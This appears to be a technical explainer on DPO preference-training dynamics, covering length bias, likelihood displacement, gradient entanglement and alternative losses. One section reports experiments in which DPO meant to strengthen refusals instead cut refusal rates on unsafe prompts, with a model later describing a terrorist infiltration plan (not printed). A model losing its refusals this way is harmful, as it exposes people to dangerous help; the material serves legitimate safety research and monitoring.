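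### How to test a run

Before training, it helps to compute the average lengths of preferred and rejected responses and the share of pairs in which the preferred one is longer. During training, checkpoints need a high token limit when they answer the development prompts, because a low limit would hide growth in response length.

Win rates also need to be corrected for length. A length-controlled win rate estimates how often the policy would win if its responses were as long as the baseline's. To calculate it, AlpacaEval 2 fits a regression to the judge's choices, with the length difference as one input, and then sets that difference to zero. When Lu and colleagues trained Tulu 2 with iterative DPO instead of ordinary DPO, responses grew from 372 to 400 tokens and the raw win rate rose from 10.7% to 12.2%, but the length-controlled win rate fell from 15.0% to 14.2%.

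Correcting for length can remove part of a real improvement if a longer response is better because it covers more. Reading a sample of the added text helps to show whether it adds substance or only length. Arena-Hard has no length penalty, and Meng and colleagues suspect that it favours longer responses.

The other test is a regression of the implicit reward on length:

$$\hat r_\theta(x, y) = c_x + k\,|y| + \text{error}$$

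The slope $k$ is the reward per additional token. The constant $c_x$ should differ between prompts because some questions need longer answers, so estimating it requires several responses per prompt. These must be sampled from the policy, because responses from the dataset can hide the effect of length. Park and colleagues found that length explained 30–46% of the variance in the implicit reward on the policy's own responses, but had little or no correlation with it on the dataset's responses.

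A positive slope suggests that responses merely got longer if average length has also grown and the length-controlled win rate has not. The slope alone doesn't show this, because on text that the policy generates, the average log-ratio at each position is a KL divergence and cannot be negative. The summed log-ratio therefore tends to grow with length even if the policy improved in other ways.

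## Checking whether the preferred response loses probability

DPO can reach a low loss while the preferred responses become less probable than they were before training, as long as the rejected ones lose even more. Suppose both responses of a pair start with a log probability of −100, and β = 0.1:

| | Preferred | Rejected | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −100 | −100 | 0 | 0.693 |
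| Run A | −95 | −125 | 3 | 0.049 |
| Run B | −110 | −140 | 3 | 0.049 |

The preferred response gained probability in run A and lost it in run B, but both runs have the same loss, margin and reward accuracy.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this fall *likelihood displacement*. By their definition, it occurs when training lowers both the loss and the average log probability of the preferred responses in the dataset. The lost probability must go to other responses. Displacement is *benign* if those are as good as the preferred response, such as the same answer in other words, and *catastrophic* if they are much worse, such as an answer that means the opposite.

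Displacement is a different problem from the poor ranking accuracy that Chen and colleagues found, because a preferred response that has lost probability is often still more probable than the rejected one.

### Training on one pair of single tokens

Earlier work attributed the fall in the preferred response's probability to limited model capacity, the interaction of many pairs or tokens, or the SFT phase. Razin and colleagues designed an experiment that avoided most of these complications. Each prompt contained a statement and asked whether the model would say it, and the answer was a single token. Half the possible answers expressed agreement (Yes, Sure), and the rest expressed refusal or hesitation (No, Never, Maybe). Statements implying that the ends justify the means were given answers from the refusing or hesitant group, so answering Yes instead of No would endorse an unwanted view.

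After one pass of SFT on 1,000 such prompts, they trained each model with DPO for 100 steps on one randomly chosen prompt, with β = 0.1. They did this ten times per pair of tokens and discarded runs in which the loss rose at any step. The table gives averages over the remaining runs. A dash in the last column means that the preferred token was not among the top three tokens by probability gain in most runs.

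| Model | Training pair | Largest fall in the preferred token's probability | Gaining tokens with a different meaning | Preferred token's change after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | none | +0.18 |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes | – |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | none | +0.71 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah | +0.84 |
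| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | none | – |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never | +0.86 |

Each of these large falls is the biggest drop between any two steps of a run. In four of the six cases, the preferred token's probability ended well above where it started, so no displacement occurred under the definition above, which compares the start with the end. In Llama's Yes-over-No runs, the probability went to "yes" and to versions of the word with a leading space, which are separate tokens with the same meaning.

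The runs that trained OLMo to prefer No over Never are the clearest catastrophic case. After five steps, the probability of Yes had risen by 0.40 on average, and Yes was among the tokens that gained the most probability in all eight runs. By step 25, nearly all the probability was on " no" with a leading space. The rise of Yes was temporary, but it may still matter in practice, because an ordinary DPO run uses each pair only once or a few times and could stop during such a rise.

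The other models give weaker evidence. After five steps, "Yes" was a top gainer in two of Gemma's ten No-over-Never runs and "Yeah" in one. In Llama's Sure-over-Yes runs, "Maybe", "No" and "Never" were each a top gainer in one run out of five. When Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment without SFT, the probability of "Yes" rose by 0.40 in seven of Gemma's ten No-over-Never runs, but not in OLMo's. With IPO instead of DPO, OLMo's probability of "Yes" rose by 0.50 within 25 steps in all ten runs. The effect therefore requires neither SFT nor DPO's particular loss, but its size varies a lot between models.

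### Why Yes can gain from a preference for No over Never

A network computes the logit of token $v$ as the inner product of the hidden state $h$ and a vector $W_v$, the token's *unembedding*. If the preferred and rejected responses are single tokens $w$ and $l$, the log probability of $w$ minus that of $l$ is $\langle W_w - W_l,\, h\rangle$. A gradient step on the hidden state moves it in the direction $W_w - W_l$, which changes the logit of any other token $z$ in proportion to $\langle W_z,\, W_w - W_l\rangle$.

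Suppose the unembeddings of Yes, No and Never are the single numbers 1, −1 and −2. Training the model to prefer No to Never moves the hidden state in the direction −1 − (−2) = +1. A step of 0.1 raises Yes's logit by 0.1, lowers No's by 0.1 and lowers Never's by 0.2. The loss improves because Never's logit falls more than No's. Subtracting Never's unembedding from No's removes much of what the two words have in common, which here includes the negation.

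Real unembeddings have many more dimensions, but $W_w - W_l$ can still be mostly perpendicular to the preferred token's unembedding. In Gemma, with No preferred over Never, the difference had a component of length 0.16 along No's unembedding and one of length 3.14 perpendicular to it. The perpendicular component was larger for all six pairs in the table.

The rate at which the preferred token's log probability changes during training is

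$$\frac{d}{dt}\log p_w = \beta\,\sigma(-m)\Big[A - (1 - p_w + p_l)\,\langle W_w, W_l\rangle - \sum_{z \ne w,\,l} p_z\,\langle W_z,\, W_w - W_l\rangle\Big]$$

where the $p$ are the current probabilities and $A$ collects the terms that are never negative. The preferred token loses probability when the two subtracted terms together exceed $A$. The first is large if the two tokens have similar unembeddings. The second is large if tokens that are already probable lie in the direction $W_w - W_l$.

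Part of $A$ comes from updates to the unembeddings. If the hidden state were frozen, only that part would remain, and the preferred token could never lose probability. So an explanation of displacement in this setting has to include changes in the hidden state.

The formula treats every hidden state as a free parameter that training can move independently, which is not true of a real network. It also describes the change at one instant, not the result of a whole run.

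### The CHES score

With longer responses, the hidden states at different positions matter too. Adding up the inner products of the tokens' output-layer gradients over all positions shows how strongly lowering the rejected response also lowers the preferred one. Each term is the inner product of two hidden states times a coefficient, and Razin and colleagues simplify the sum by setting every coefficient to 1. With $H_w$ and $H_l$ as the sums of the hidden states over all positions of the two responses, this gives the *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES):

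$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's probability. If $H_w$ = (3, 0), a similar rejected response with $H_l$ = (4, 1) has a score of 12 − 9 = 3, and a dissimilar one with $H_l$ = (1, 3) has a score of 3 − 9 = −6. The score relies on a rough simplification, since only about 69% of the coefficients are positive in the models and datasets that Razin and colleagues checked, so it needs an empirical test.

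They computed CHES scores for 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and took five subsets of 512 pairs: those with the lowest scores, those with the highest, and those around the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They trained each model on each subset separately, for one pass. Preferred responses gained probability on the lowest-scoring subset, and they did worse as the subset's score rose, losing the most probability on the highest-scoring one. The subsets ranked in the same order for all models, and results were similar on a second dataset and with IPO.

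Two other measures of similarity didn't predict the fall: edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one response into the other, and the inner product of the two responses' final hidden states. Two responses can therefore have similar wording without causing displacement.

Part of CHES's success may come from response length. Almost all inner products between hidden states are positive (over 99% for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback), so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to the score. If every hidden state were the same unit vector, a 100-token preferred response and a 200-token rejected one would score 100 × 200 − 100² = 10,000. With the lengths reversed, the score would be −20,000. Razin and colleagues' examples fit this pattern: one high-scoring pair has 268 preferred and 564 rejected tokens, and one low-scoring pair has 508 and 16. They did not compare CHES with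 the difference in length alone, which takes almost no computation.

For filtering data, they use a version that replaces the two sums with averages, $\bar h_w$ and $\bar h_l$:

$$\overline{\mathrm{CHES}} = \langle \bar h_w, \bar h_l\rangle - \|\bar h_w\|^2$$

In the extreme case above, this gives 0 whatever the lengths.

### Refusal training that reduced refusals

The most serious result comes from an attempt by Razin and colleagues to train two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to refuse unsafe requests more often. Both models already refused most of the requests in SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe prompts. Each model generated two responses to each prompt, and a judge model classified each response as a refusal or not. If only one response was a refusal, it became the preferred response. Otherwise, a general reward model chose between the two.

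One pass of DPO over these pairs reduced the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. The pairs were meant only to teach refusal, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness does not explain the result.

In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. In one example, the prompt asked how a terrorist organisation could infiltrate a government agency. Both of Gemma's responses in the pair began "I cannot provide", but after training Gemma gave the steps. The shared words make each response a refusal, but they cancel out of the DPO loss, so the pair gives no direct signal to keep them. The label depends only on which wording the reward model scored higher. After the first difference, the two responses still have similar hidden states, so lowering the probability of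 the rejected refusal tends to lower that of the preferred one as well. The pair doesn't include a response that complies with the request, and the loss doesn't change if such a response gains probability.

When a pair contains a preferred refusal and a compliant response, the two usually differ from the start, and the update directly lowers the probability of complying. The length-normalised CHES score reflects this, since these mixed pairs tended to score lower than pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals.

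Razin and colleagues also trained separately on pairs of two refusals and pairs of two non-refusals, and the refusal rate dropped in both cases. The explanation above fits the pairs of refusals. In the pairs of non-refusals, the preferred response is itself unsafe, so a fall in its probability can't explain the drop in refusals. Something else must contribute, perhaps the direct push towards the preferred unsafe response or more general damage from training.

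The learning rate may have contributed too. Razin and colleagues chose the largest of five values that still lowered the loss, 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is five to ten times the values that OLMo's developers and Yuan and colleagues used for general instruction data. The experiment shows that a run can lower the DPO loss and undo safety training at the same time, but not how often this happens at gentler settings. Razin and colleagues don't claim that it happens in every setting.

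### Filtering the pairs

The table shows the average change in the log probability of the preferred responses for four ways of training. Each "gold" pair combines a human-labelled refusal and non-refusal taken from various other models. The filtered dataset contains only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores.

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
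|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | fell sharply |
| DPO plus an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | did not fall |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | did not fall |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | rose more than with the SFT term |

Filtering worked better than the other repair that used the original responses. But it kept only 5% of about 370 training pairs, or about 18, which is fewer than one batch of 32. Training on all the pairs took about 12 updates, and training on the filtered set took far fewer. The comparison didn't include a random selection of 18 pairs, which would have separated the effect of choosing the right pairs from the effect of training less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but the refusal rate dropped again when more were kept.

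For refusal training, a simpler rule would be to discard pairs in which both responses refuse or both comply. CHES requires only one forward pass over the data and could be more useful where responses have no obvious categories. Razin and colleagues leave open whether filtering by CHES improves general instruction following.

The last row of the table shows that the preferred responses lost a lot of probability in the filtered runs, even though the models refused more often. For Llama, the fall of 27.7 in these runs isn't clearly smaller than the fall of 48.1 in the harmful runs, where the standard deviation between runs was 22.1. A developer monitoring only log probability could not have told which model was safe.

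### Why a fall is often expected

Rafailov and colleagues argue that the preferred responses should lose probability in a standard DPO run. The argument, which first appeared in *From r to Q*, starts from the common practice of fine-tuning the reference model on the preferred responses. These responses then resemble samples from the reference model, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_w}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}\right] \approx \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

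The average log-ratio over the reference model's samples is the negative of the forward KL divergence, which takes the models in the opposite order from the RLHF penalty. A KL divergence cannot be negative, so this average starts at 0 and becomes negative as soon as the policy changes these probabilities. In the earlier example, where the policy moves the probabilities of two responses from 0.5 each to 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.5 × 0.59 − 0.5 × 1.61 = −0.51, even if the first response is much better.

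Rafailov and colleagues tested whether this drop in likelihood hurts performance by comparing it with win rates in their Pythia experiments. As the average log-ratio of held-out preferred responses became more negative, win rates rose and then fell, as they also did when KL divergence increased. They conclude that decreasing likelihoods need not be a problem and are even necessary for improvement.

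The first half of this conclusion is well supported, but the second holds only if the preferred responses are typical of the reference model. When they are clearly better than its average response, they can gain probability. In the earlier example with three responses and β = 1, the optimal policy has an average log-ratio of −0.42 over the reference model's samples. But if each pair consists of two different responses drawn at random, the preferred ones are better than average, and their average log-ratio under the same policy is +0.07. Standard DPO also raised the probability of the preferred responses on Razin and colleagues' gold pairs and on their low-scoring UltraFeedback subsets.

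The argument may apply to the refusal experiment even though the reference models were not fine-tuned on the preferred responses. The models wrote these responses themselves, and the choice between two refusals was nearly arbitrary, so the preferred ones were close to ordinary samples. If the argument applies, a fall in their probability was to be expected. The size of the change indicates how far the policy had moved, but we can't tell from its size or sign what replaced the refusals. The two positions are compatible because Rafailov and colleagues explain why preferred responses lose probability, while Razin and colleagues show that this probability can move to bad responses.

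### Reports from other models

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) lists eleven papers that report DPO lowering the probability of both responses. *ACPO* (2026) found the same pattern in models that process images and text. Under DPO, the implicit reward of the preferred responses rose briefly, then fell markedly after step 1,000. *ACPO* promotes a competing loss, but its curves agree with earlier findings for text models.

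The number of pairs also matters. When Kim and colleagues took their single gradient step on a whole dataset instead of one pair, many preferred responses became less probable. They suggest that responses with related meanings interfere with one another. Razin and colleagues' theory also allows for this, because updates for other prompts can make a preferred response less probable, most obviously when the same response is rejected for another prompt. The next section covers gradient entanglement, the coupling between the two responses of a pair.

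These reports confirm that the preferred response loses probability, but not that the model refuses less often. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still uses Razin and colleagues' Gemma example to illustrate the danger. Both models in that experiment are small by current standards, so a developer should treat the size of the drop in refusals as a warning and measure refusals in each new run.

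### What to log, and when to worry

Before training, a developer can check the data by counting the pairs in which both responses have the same outcome, such as two refusals or two wrong answers. If most pairs are like this, as in the refusal experiment, the labels provide little information about the behaviour the developer wants to teach. Ranking the pairs by length-normalised CHES and reading the highest-scoring ones can reveal other near-duplicates. The scores depend on the model's hidden states, so a threshold from one model doesn't apply to another.

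The log probabilities of preferred and rejected responses should be plotted separately during training, for both the training pairs and a fixed held-out set. If the log contains only implicit rewards, dividing them by β gives the change in log probability from the reference model. For example, with β = 0.1, a reward of −4.8 for a preferred response means that its log probability has fallen by 48. The share of pairs whose preferred response has lost probability is also useful, because a few long responses can dominate the average.

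Dividing each fall in log-probability by the number of tokens makes it easier to interpret. A fall of 48 over 400 tokens is 0.12 per token, so a typical token keeps about 89% of its earlier probability. Over a 40-token refusal, the same fall is 1.2 per token, and a typical token keeps only about 30%. The average can still hide a large change in a single token. If that token begins a refusal, the whole response can change, so it is worth plotting the first few tokens separately.

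The decisive check is to sample the policy's responses to the training and development prompts at each checkpoint, classify them and compare the proportions with those of the starting model. A few hundred prompts are enough to detect a large drop in refusals. With 370 prompts and a refusal rate of 74%, the standard error is about 2.3 percentage points. With the 65 or so prompts that Razin and colleagues held out, it is about 5.4 points.

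A moderate fall in the probability of the preferred responses needs no action if win rates are still rising and refusal and accuracy checks are stable. If win rates have levelled off and the fall continues, the policy is probably past its best checkpoint. A drop in refusals on unsafe prompts is a reason to stop training immediately, whatever the loss or the general win rate, because a win rate measured on ordinary chat may not include any responses to unsafe prompts.

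The threshold should be lower for maths and code. Razin and colleagues point out that only a few responses to such a prompt are correct, so almost any probability that a correct solution loses goes to a wrong one. The exception is probability that moves to a different wording of the same solution. Running the tests or checking the final answers will show whether this happened.

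## Why the two probabilities move together, and losses that counter it

Each DPO update has one term that raises the preferred response's log probability and another that lowers the rejected response's. Because both responses depend on the same parameters, the second term can also lower the preferred response's log probability. When this decrease is larger than the increase from the first term, the preferred response becomes less likely.

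### One gradient step

Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ and $\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$. A descent step with learning rate η on one pair changes the parameters by $C(g_w - g_l)$, where $C = \eta\beta\sigma(-m)$. For a small step, the change in a log probability is the inner product of its gradient with the change in the parameters:

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \approx C\big(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

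Yuan, Zeng and colleagues call this coupling *gradient entanglement* in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024). The preferred response loses probability when the inner product $\langle g_w, g_l \rangle$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$, and the rejected response gains probability when the inner product exceeds $\|g_l\|^2$.

Suppose the gradients have norms 2 and 3 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. Their inner product is 2 × 3 × 0.8 = 4.8, so the preferred response changes by 4 − 4.8 = −0.8 and the rejected one by 4.8 − 9 = −4.2, in units of $C$. The log-ratio difference still grows by 3.4. The table compares this case with three others:

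| Norm of $g_w$ | Norm of $g_l$ | Cosine | Change in preferred | Change in rejected | Growth of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.5 | +1.0 | −6.0 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.8 | −0.8 | −4.2 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.8 | +1.8 | −1.8 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.8 | +4.2 | +0.8 | 3.4 |

The last column equals $\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which cannot be negative, so the loss improves in all four cases. The preferred response's probability falls only if the cosine is larger than $\|g_w\|/\|g_l\|$, which requires the rejected response to have the longer gradient. Yuan and colleagues observed that it often does, probably because a token's softmax gradient grows as its probability falls, and rejected tokens lose probability during training.

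β, the learning rate and the gradient weight appear only in $C$. For a single pair, changing them alters the size of both movements but not their direction. The same is true of Park and colleagues' length term. In a real batch, the gradients of other pairs add their own inner products, so these formulas don't predict a whole run.

### What happened in training runs

Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B chat models on the Reddit summaries with several preference losses and tracked the log probabilities of held-out pairs. Under every loss, the log probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses tended to rise and fall together from step to step. With DPO and with the length term, both usually ended lower. In one run they show, both ended higher, which would be a problem if the rejected responses were unsafe.

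Losses with an explicit term for the preferred response's likelihood consistently raised that response's probability. The experiments did not compare the quality of the responses.

### Why nearly identical responses are a hard case

Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues reported in 2024 that DPO lowers the preferred response's probability when the two responses differ in only a few tokens. In the earlier example about the war ending in 1945 or 1943, both responses continue with the same words after the year. If the network represents the two contexts almost identically, the upward and downward pushes on each of these words partly cancel. The remaining update changes the logits in proportion to $p^l - p^w$, the probabilities predicted after 1943 minus those predicted after 1945. Pal and colleagues assume that the correct year makes each later word of the sentence more probable and every alternative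 less probable. Under this assumption, the word's logit falls and the alternatives' logits rise in both contexts.

Suppose the policy gives "Germany" a probability of 0.9 after 1945 and 0.6 after 1943, with the rest on one other word. The logit of "Germany" falls by 0.3 and the other word's logit rises by 0.3, again up to a common factor. The log probability of "Germany" then falls by 0.06 after 1945 and by 0.24 after 1943. Both responses become less likely, but the log probability of the rejected one falls more, so the loss decreases.

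The loss changes the probability of the year as intended. If 1945 and 1943 are single tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, the log probability of 1945 rises by 1 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. Fourteen later words like "Germany" are enough to cancel this gain. Yuan and colleagues prove the general pattern for a simplified model that treats the logits as trainable parameters. Token probabilities stay the same before the first difference between the responses, the preferred token becomes more probable at the difference, and the shared tokens after it become less probable. If a later word is more probable after the wrong token, its log probability rises in both responses instead.

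They tested this with GPT-2 small, which had to label the sentiment of short statements. The two responses differed only in "positive" or "negative", and the researchers varied the text around that word:

| Example of the preferred response | Preferred log probability |
|---|---|
| "Positive." | rose |
| "Positive sentiment." | fell |
| "Positive sentiment based on my judgement." | fell more |

The gradients of "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those of some shared words had a cosine near 1. The experiment supports the claim that shared later words cause the preferred response's probability to fall. But in the two cases where it fell, the measured inner product was still below $\|g_w\|^2$, so the one-step formula wrongly predicted a rise. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the first-order approximation was too loose.

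They also prove that when a policy assigns several tokens equal probability and its hidden states are frozen, a single preferred token always gains probability, as Razin and colleagues' formula implies.

### Rescaling the gradients or masking shared tokens

A loss can also give the two gradients different coefficients, $d_w$ for the preferred response and $d_l$ for the rejected one. The preferred response then rises and the rejected one falls if

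$$\langle g_w, g_l\rangle < \frac{d_w}{d_l}\,\|g_w\|^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \langle g_w, g_l\rangle < \frac{d_l}{d_w}\,\|g_l\|^2$$

If the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities have norms 2 and 3 and a cosine of 0.8, the ratio of their weights in the update, $d_w/d_l$, must lie between 4.8/4 = 1.2 and 9/4.8 = 1.875 for a small step to make the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable. DPO's ratio is 1, so both become less probable. With a ratio above 1.875, both become more probable.

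The first remedy Yuan and colleagues propose is to divide each gradient by its own norm. This sets the ratio to $\|g_l\|/\|g_w\|$, which is 1.5 in the example. The preferred response then changes by +0.4 and the rejected one by −0.6. For any positive cosine below 1, the preferred response rises and the rejected one falls, as intended. However, training needs the gradient of each response separately, which an ordinary batched backward pass does not provide.

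Their other proposal is a sparse token mask, learned together with the policy:

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\sum_{t} M_t^w a_t^w - \sum_{t} M_t^l a_t^l\Big) + \kappa\Big(\sum_t M_t^w + \sum_t M_t^l\Big)$$

$M_t$ is 1 if a learned weight for token $t$ exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. A hard threshold has no useful gradient, so in practice a steep sigmoid replaces it. Each token that remains in the loss adds a penalty of κ, so training should keep only the tokens that contribute most to the margin. If the mask removes the shared words that follow "1945", the loss no longer directly lowers their probability.

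Yuan and colleagues tested neither remedy. Judging by the formula, the mask may have two problems. At the start of training, all log-ratios are 0, so keeping a token brings no benefit and removing every token minimises the penalty. Later, the mask can improve the loss by masking tokens the model gets wrong. In the earlier worked pair, the third preferred token had a log-ratio of −0.1 and the third rejected token had +0.1. Masking both increases the log-ratio difference from 2.0 to 2.2 without correcting either.

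### The squeezing effect

Lowering a rejected response also changes the probabilities of responses outside the pair. When an update pushes down one token, the softmax gradient raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's current probability. The most probable token gets the largest increase. The table shows a step of size 1 in a vocabulary of four tokens:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
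| Before | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.010 |
| After pushing D down | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| After pushing A down instead | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.012 |

D had almost no probability to lose, so most of A's gain came from B and C. Pushing down A, the most likely token, spread its probability over the other tokens.

Ren and Sutherland named this the *squeezing effect*. According to the summary of their work in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), DPO lowers the probability of every response except the most likely one. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces a similar shift in multiclass logistic regression, so the effect doesn't require DPO or a language model. *SPS* (2026) describes it in reinforcement learning, where it makes a model's outputs less varied.

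In DPO, the effect cannot occur at the first token where the responses differ. Both tokens have the same context there, so the upward and downward pushes on all other tokens cancel. After that point the contexts differ, and the rejected response's tokens receive only the downward push. The change then reaches other contexts through the shared parameters. Ren and Sutherland describe this with a formula for one step of training on $(x, y)$, restated in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026):

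$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\, \mathcal{A}(x')\, \mathcal{K}(x', x)\, \mathcal{G}(x, y)$$

$\mathcal{G}$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits at $x$. $\mathcal{K}$ measures how strongly a change in the logits at $x$ carries over to $x'$, and $\mathcal{A}$ converts the resulting logit changes into log-probability changes. If the network treats the two contexts as similar, squeezing in the rejected response also concentrates probability in the preferred response. In the example, the preferred response loses probability if its next token is B or C.

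*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, attributes the problem to "easy negatives", rejected responses to which the policy already assigns low probability. It argues that DPO's weighting often fails to shrink their gradients enough. The gradient weight starts at 0.5 even for a rejected response that the policy would almost never generate. *Gradient-Gated DPO* weakens the gradient from a rejected response whose probability is already extremely low. Sampling the rejected responses from the policy should also help, because they are then less likely to consist of improbable tokens.

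### Five losses and what they cost

Most repairs researchers have tested change the coefficients $d_w$ and $d_l$. In the table, $A_w$ and $A_l$ are the log-ratios of the whole responses, so $m = \beta(A_w - A_l)$.

| Method | Loss for one pair | Ratio $d_w/d_l$ |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood term | $-\log\sigma(m) - \frac{\alpha}{T_w}\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ | $1 + \frac{\alpha}{T_w\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)}$ |
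| DPO-Positive | $-\log\sigma\big(m - \lambda\max(0, -A_w)\big)$ | $1 + \lambda/\beta$ if $A_w < 0$, otherwise 1 |
| DPO-Shift | $-\log\sigma\big(\beta A_w - f\beta A_l\big)$ | $1/f$ |
| SquaredPO | $-\log\sigma\big(\beta A_w e^{-A_w} - \beta A_l e^{-A_l}\big)$ | $\frac{1 - A_w}{1 - A_l}\,e^{A_l - A_w}$ |
| N-DPO | length-normalised DPO plus a penalty on total likelihood | changes during training |

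None of these losses requires another model or forward pass, because DPO already computes all the log probabilities they use. The main drawback is one more setting to tune, except with SquaredPO, which doesn't add one.

The **likelihood term** is an SFT loss on the preferred response, added to DPO with weight α. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan et al., 2024) averages this loss over tokens and uses α = 1 with β = 0.1. For a 200-token preferred response, the gradient coefficient on its log probability starts at 1.1 times the rejected response's, when DPO's gradient weight is 0.5. The ratio rises to 1.5 once that weight falls to 0.1, so the term gains influence as DPO's gradient shrinks. Summing the log probabilities instead of averaging them would give a starting ratio of 21, and the SFT loss would dominate. TRL, an open-source training library, can combine the two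 losses, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a configuration with equal weights.

**DPO-Positive.** Pal and colleagues' loss is ordinary DPO as long as the preferred response is at least as probable as under the reference model. Below that level, the penalty takes effect. Yuan and colleagues used λ = 50 and β = 0.1, which by the formula in the table gives a ratio of 501, so the update is almost pure SFT until the preferred response has recovered. (Multiplying the penalty by β as well would reduce the ratio to 51.)

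In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) multiply the rejected response's log-ratio by a factor $f$ slightly below 1. In the example with gradient norms 2 and 3, setting $f$ = 0.75 raises the preferred response's log-probability by 0.4 and lowers the rejected one's by 1.95, so the margin grows by 2.35 instead of 3.4. This illustrates a trade-off that Yang, Jiang and colleagues prove. When the two gradients have a positive inner product, a smaller $f$ makes the preferred response more likely but usually reduces the margin. The inner product was positive for 71.4% of UltraFeedback's test pairs, so a smaller $f$ works against the preferred response in the rest.

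Even a factor near 1 matters because a joint fall now changes the loss. If both log-ratios fall by 100 and β = 0.1, DPO's margin stays the same, but with $f$ = 0.95 the margin drops by 0.5. With $f$ = 1.05 it would rise by 0.5, so making both responses less probable would lower the loss. When Yang and colleagues tried 1.05 on Llama 3 8B, the model soon produced unreadable text.

**SquaredPO.** *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* replaces the KL divergence in the RLHF objective with another penalty of the form $\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, f(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, where $f$ is a function unrelated to DPO-Shift's factor. The derivation of DPO then gives a reward of $\beta f'(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that cancels. The KL divergence has $f(t) = t \log t$, and SquaredPO uses $f(t) = (\log t)^2/2$.

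The paper's argument depends on $c$, the point at which $f$ is lowest. The DPO loss also fits an objective that penalises changes only on the responses in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as those inside it, the optimal policy for that objective gives every response in the dataset at most $c$ times its reference probability. The value of $c$ is 0.37 for the KL divergence, 0.57 for χPO and 1 for SquaredPO. The theory therefore shows that $c \ge 1$ is necessary to avoid a fall in these probabilities, but not that it is sufficient.

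SquaredPO protects against entanglement by ending the push on the rejected response early, not by improving the ratio. If the log-ratios are −1 and −2, its ratio is 0.25, which favours pushing the rejected response down. With β = 0.01, its margin reaches 2.2 once the rejected response has become about 55 times less probable, while DPO needs a log-ratio difference of 220 to reach the same margin.

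**N-DPO.** Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, average DPO's log-ratios over tokens and add

$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \bar\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x) + \bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)^2$$

where $\bar\pi(y \mid x) = \pi(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If both responses start at 0.5, moving them to 0.6 and 0.4 costs nothing, but moving them to 0.5 and 0.3 incurs a penalty of 0.05λ. The preferred response has to gain roughly what the rejected one loses. The idea is to keep probability from moving to unseen responses. However, these averages do not add up to 1 over all responses, so the penalty only approximates that goal.

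### Results on maths problems

Pang and colleagues tested the likelihood term on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, starting from Llama 2 70B Chat. The model generated 30 solutions per problem, and each pair combined a correct solution with an incorrect one.

| Training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.6% |
| DPO | 61.8% |
| SFT on the preferred solutions, then DPO | 60.3% |
| SFT on the preferred solutions | 65.2% |
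| DPO with the likelihood term | 73.1% |
| The same, after four rounds of new pairs | 81.6% |

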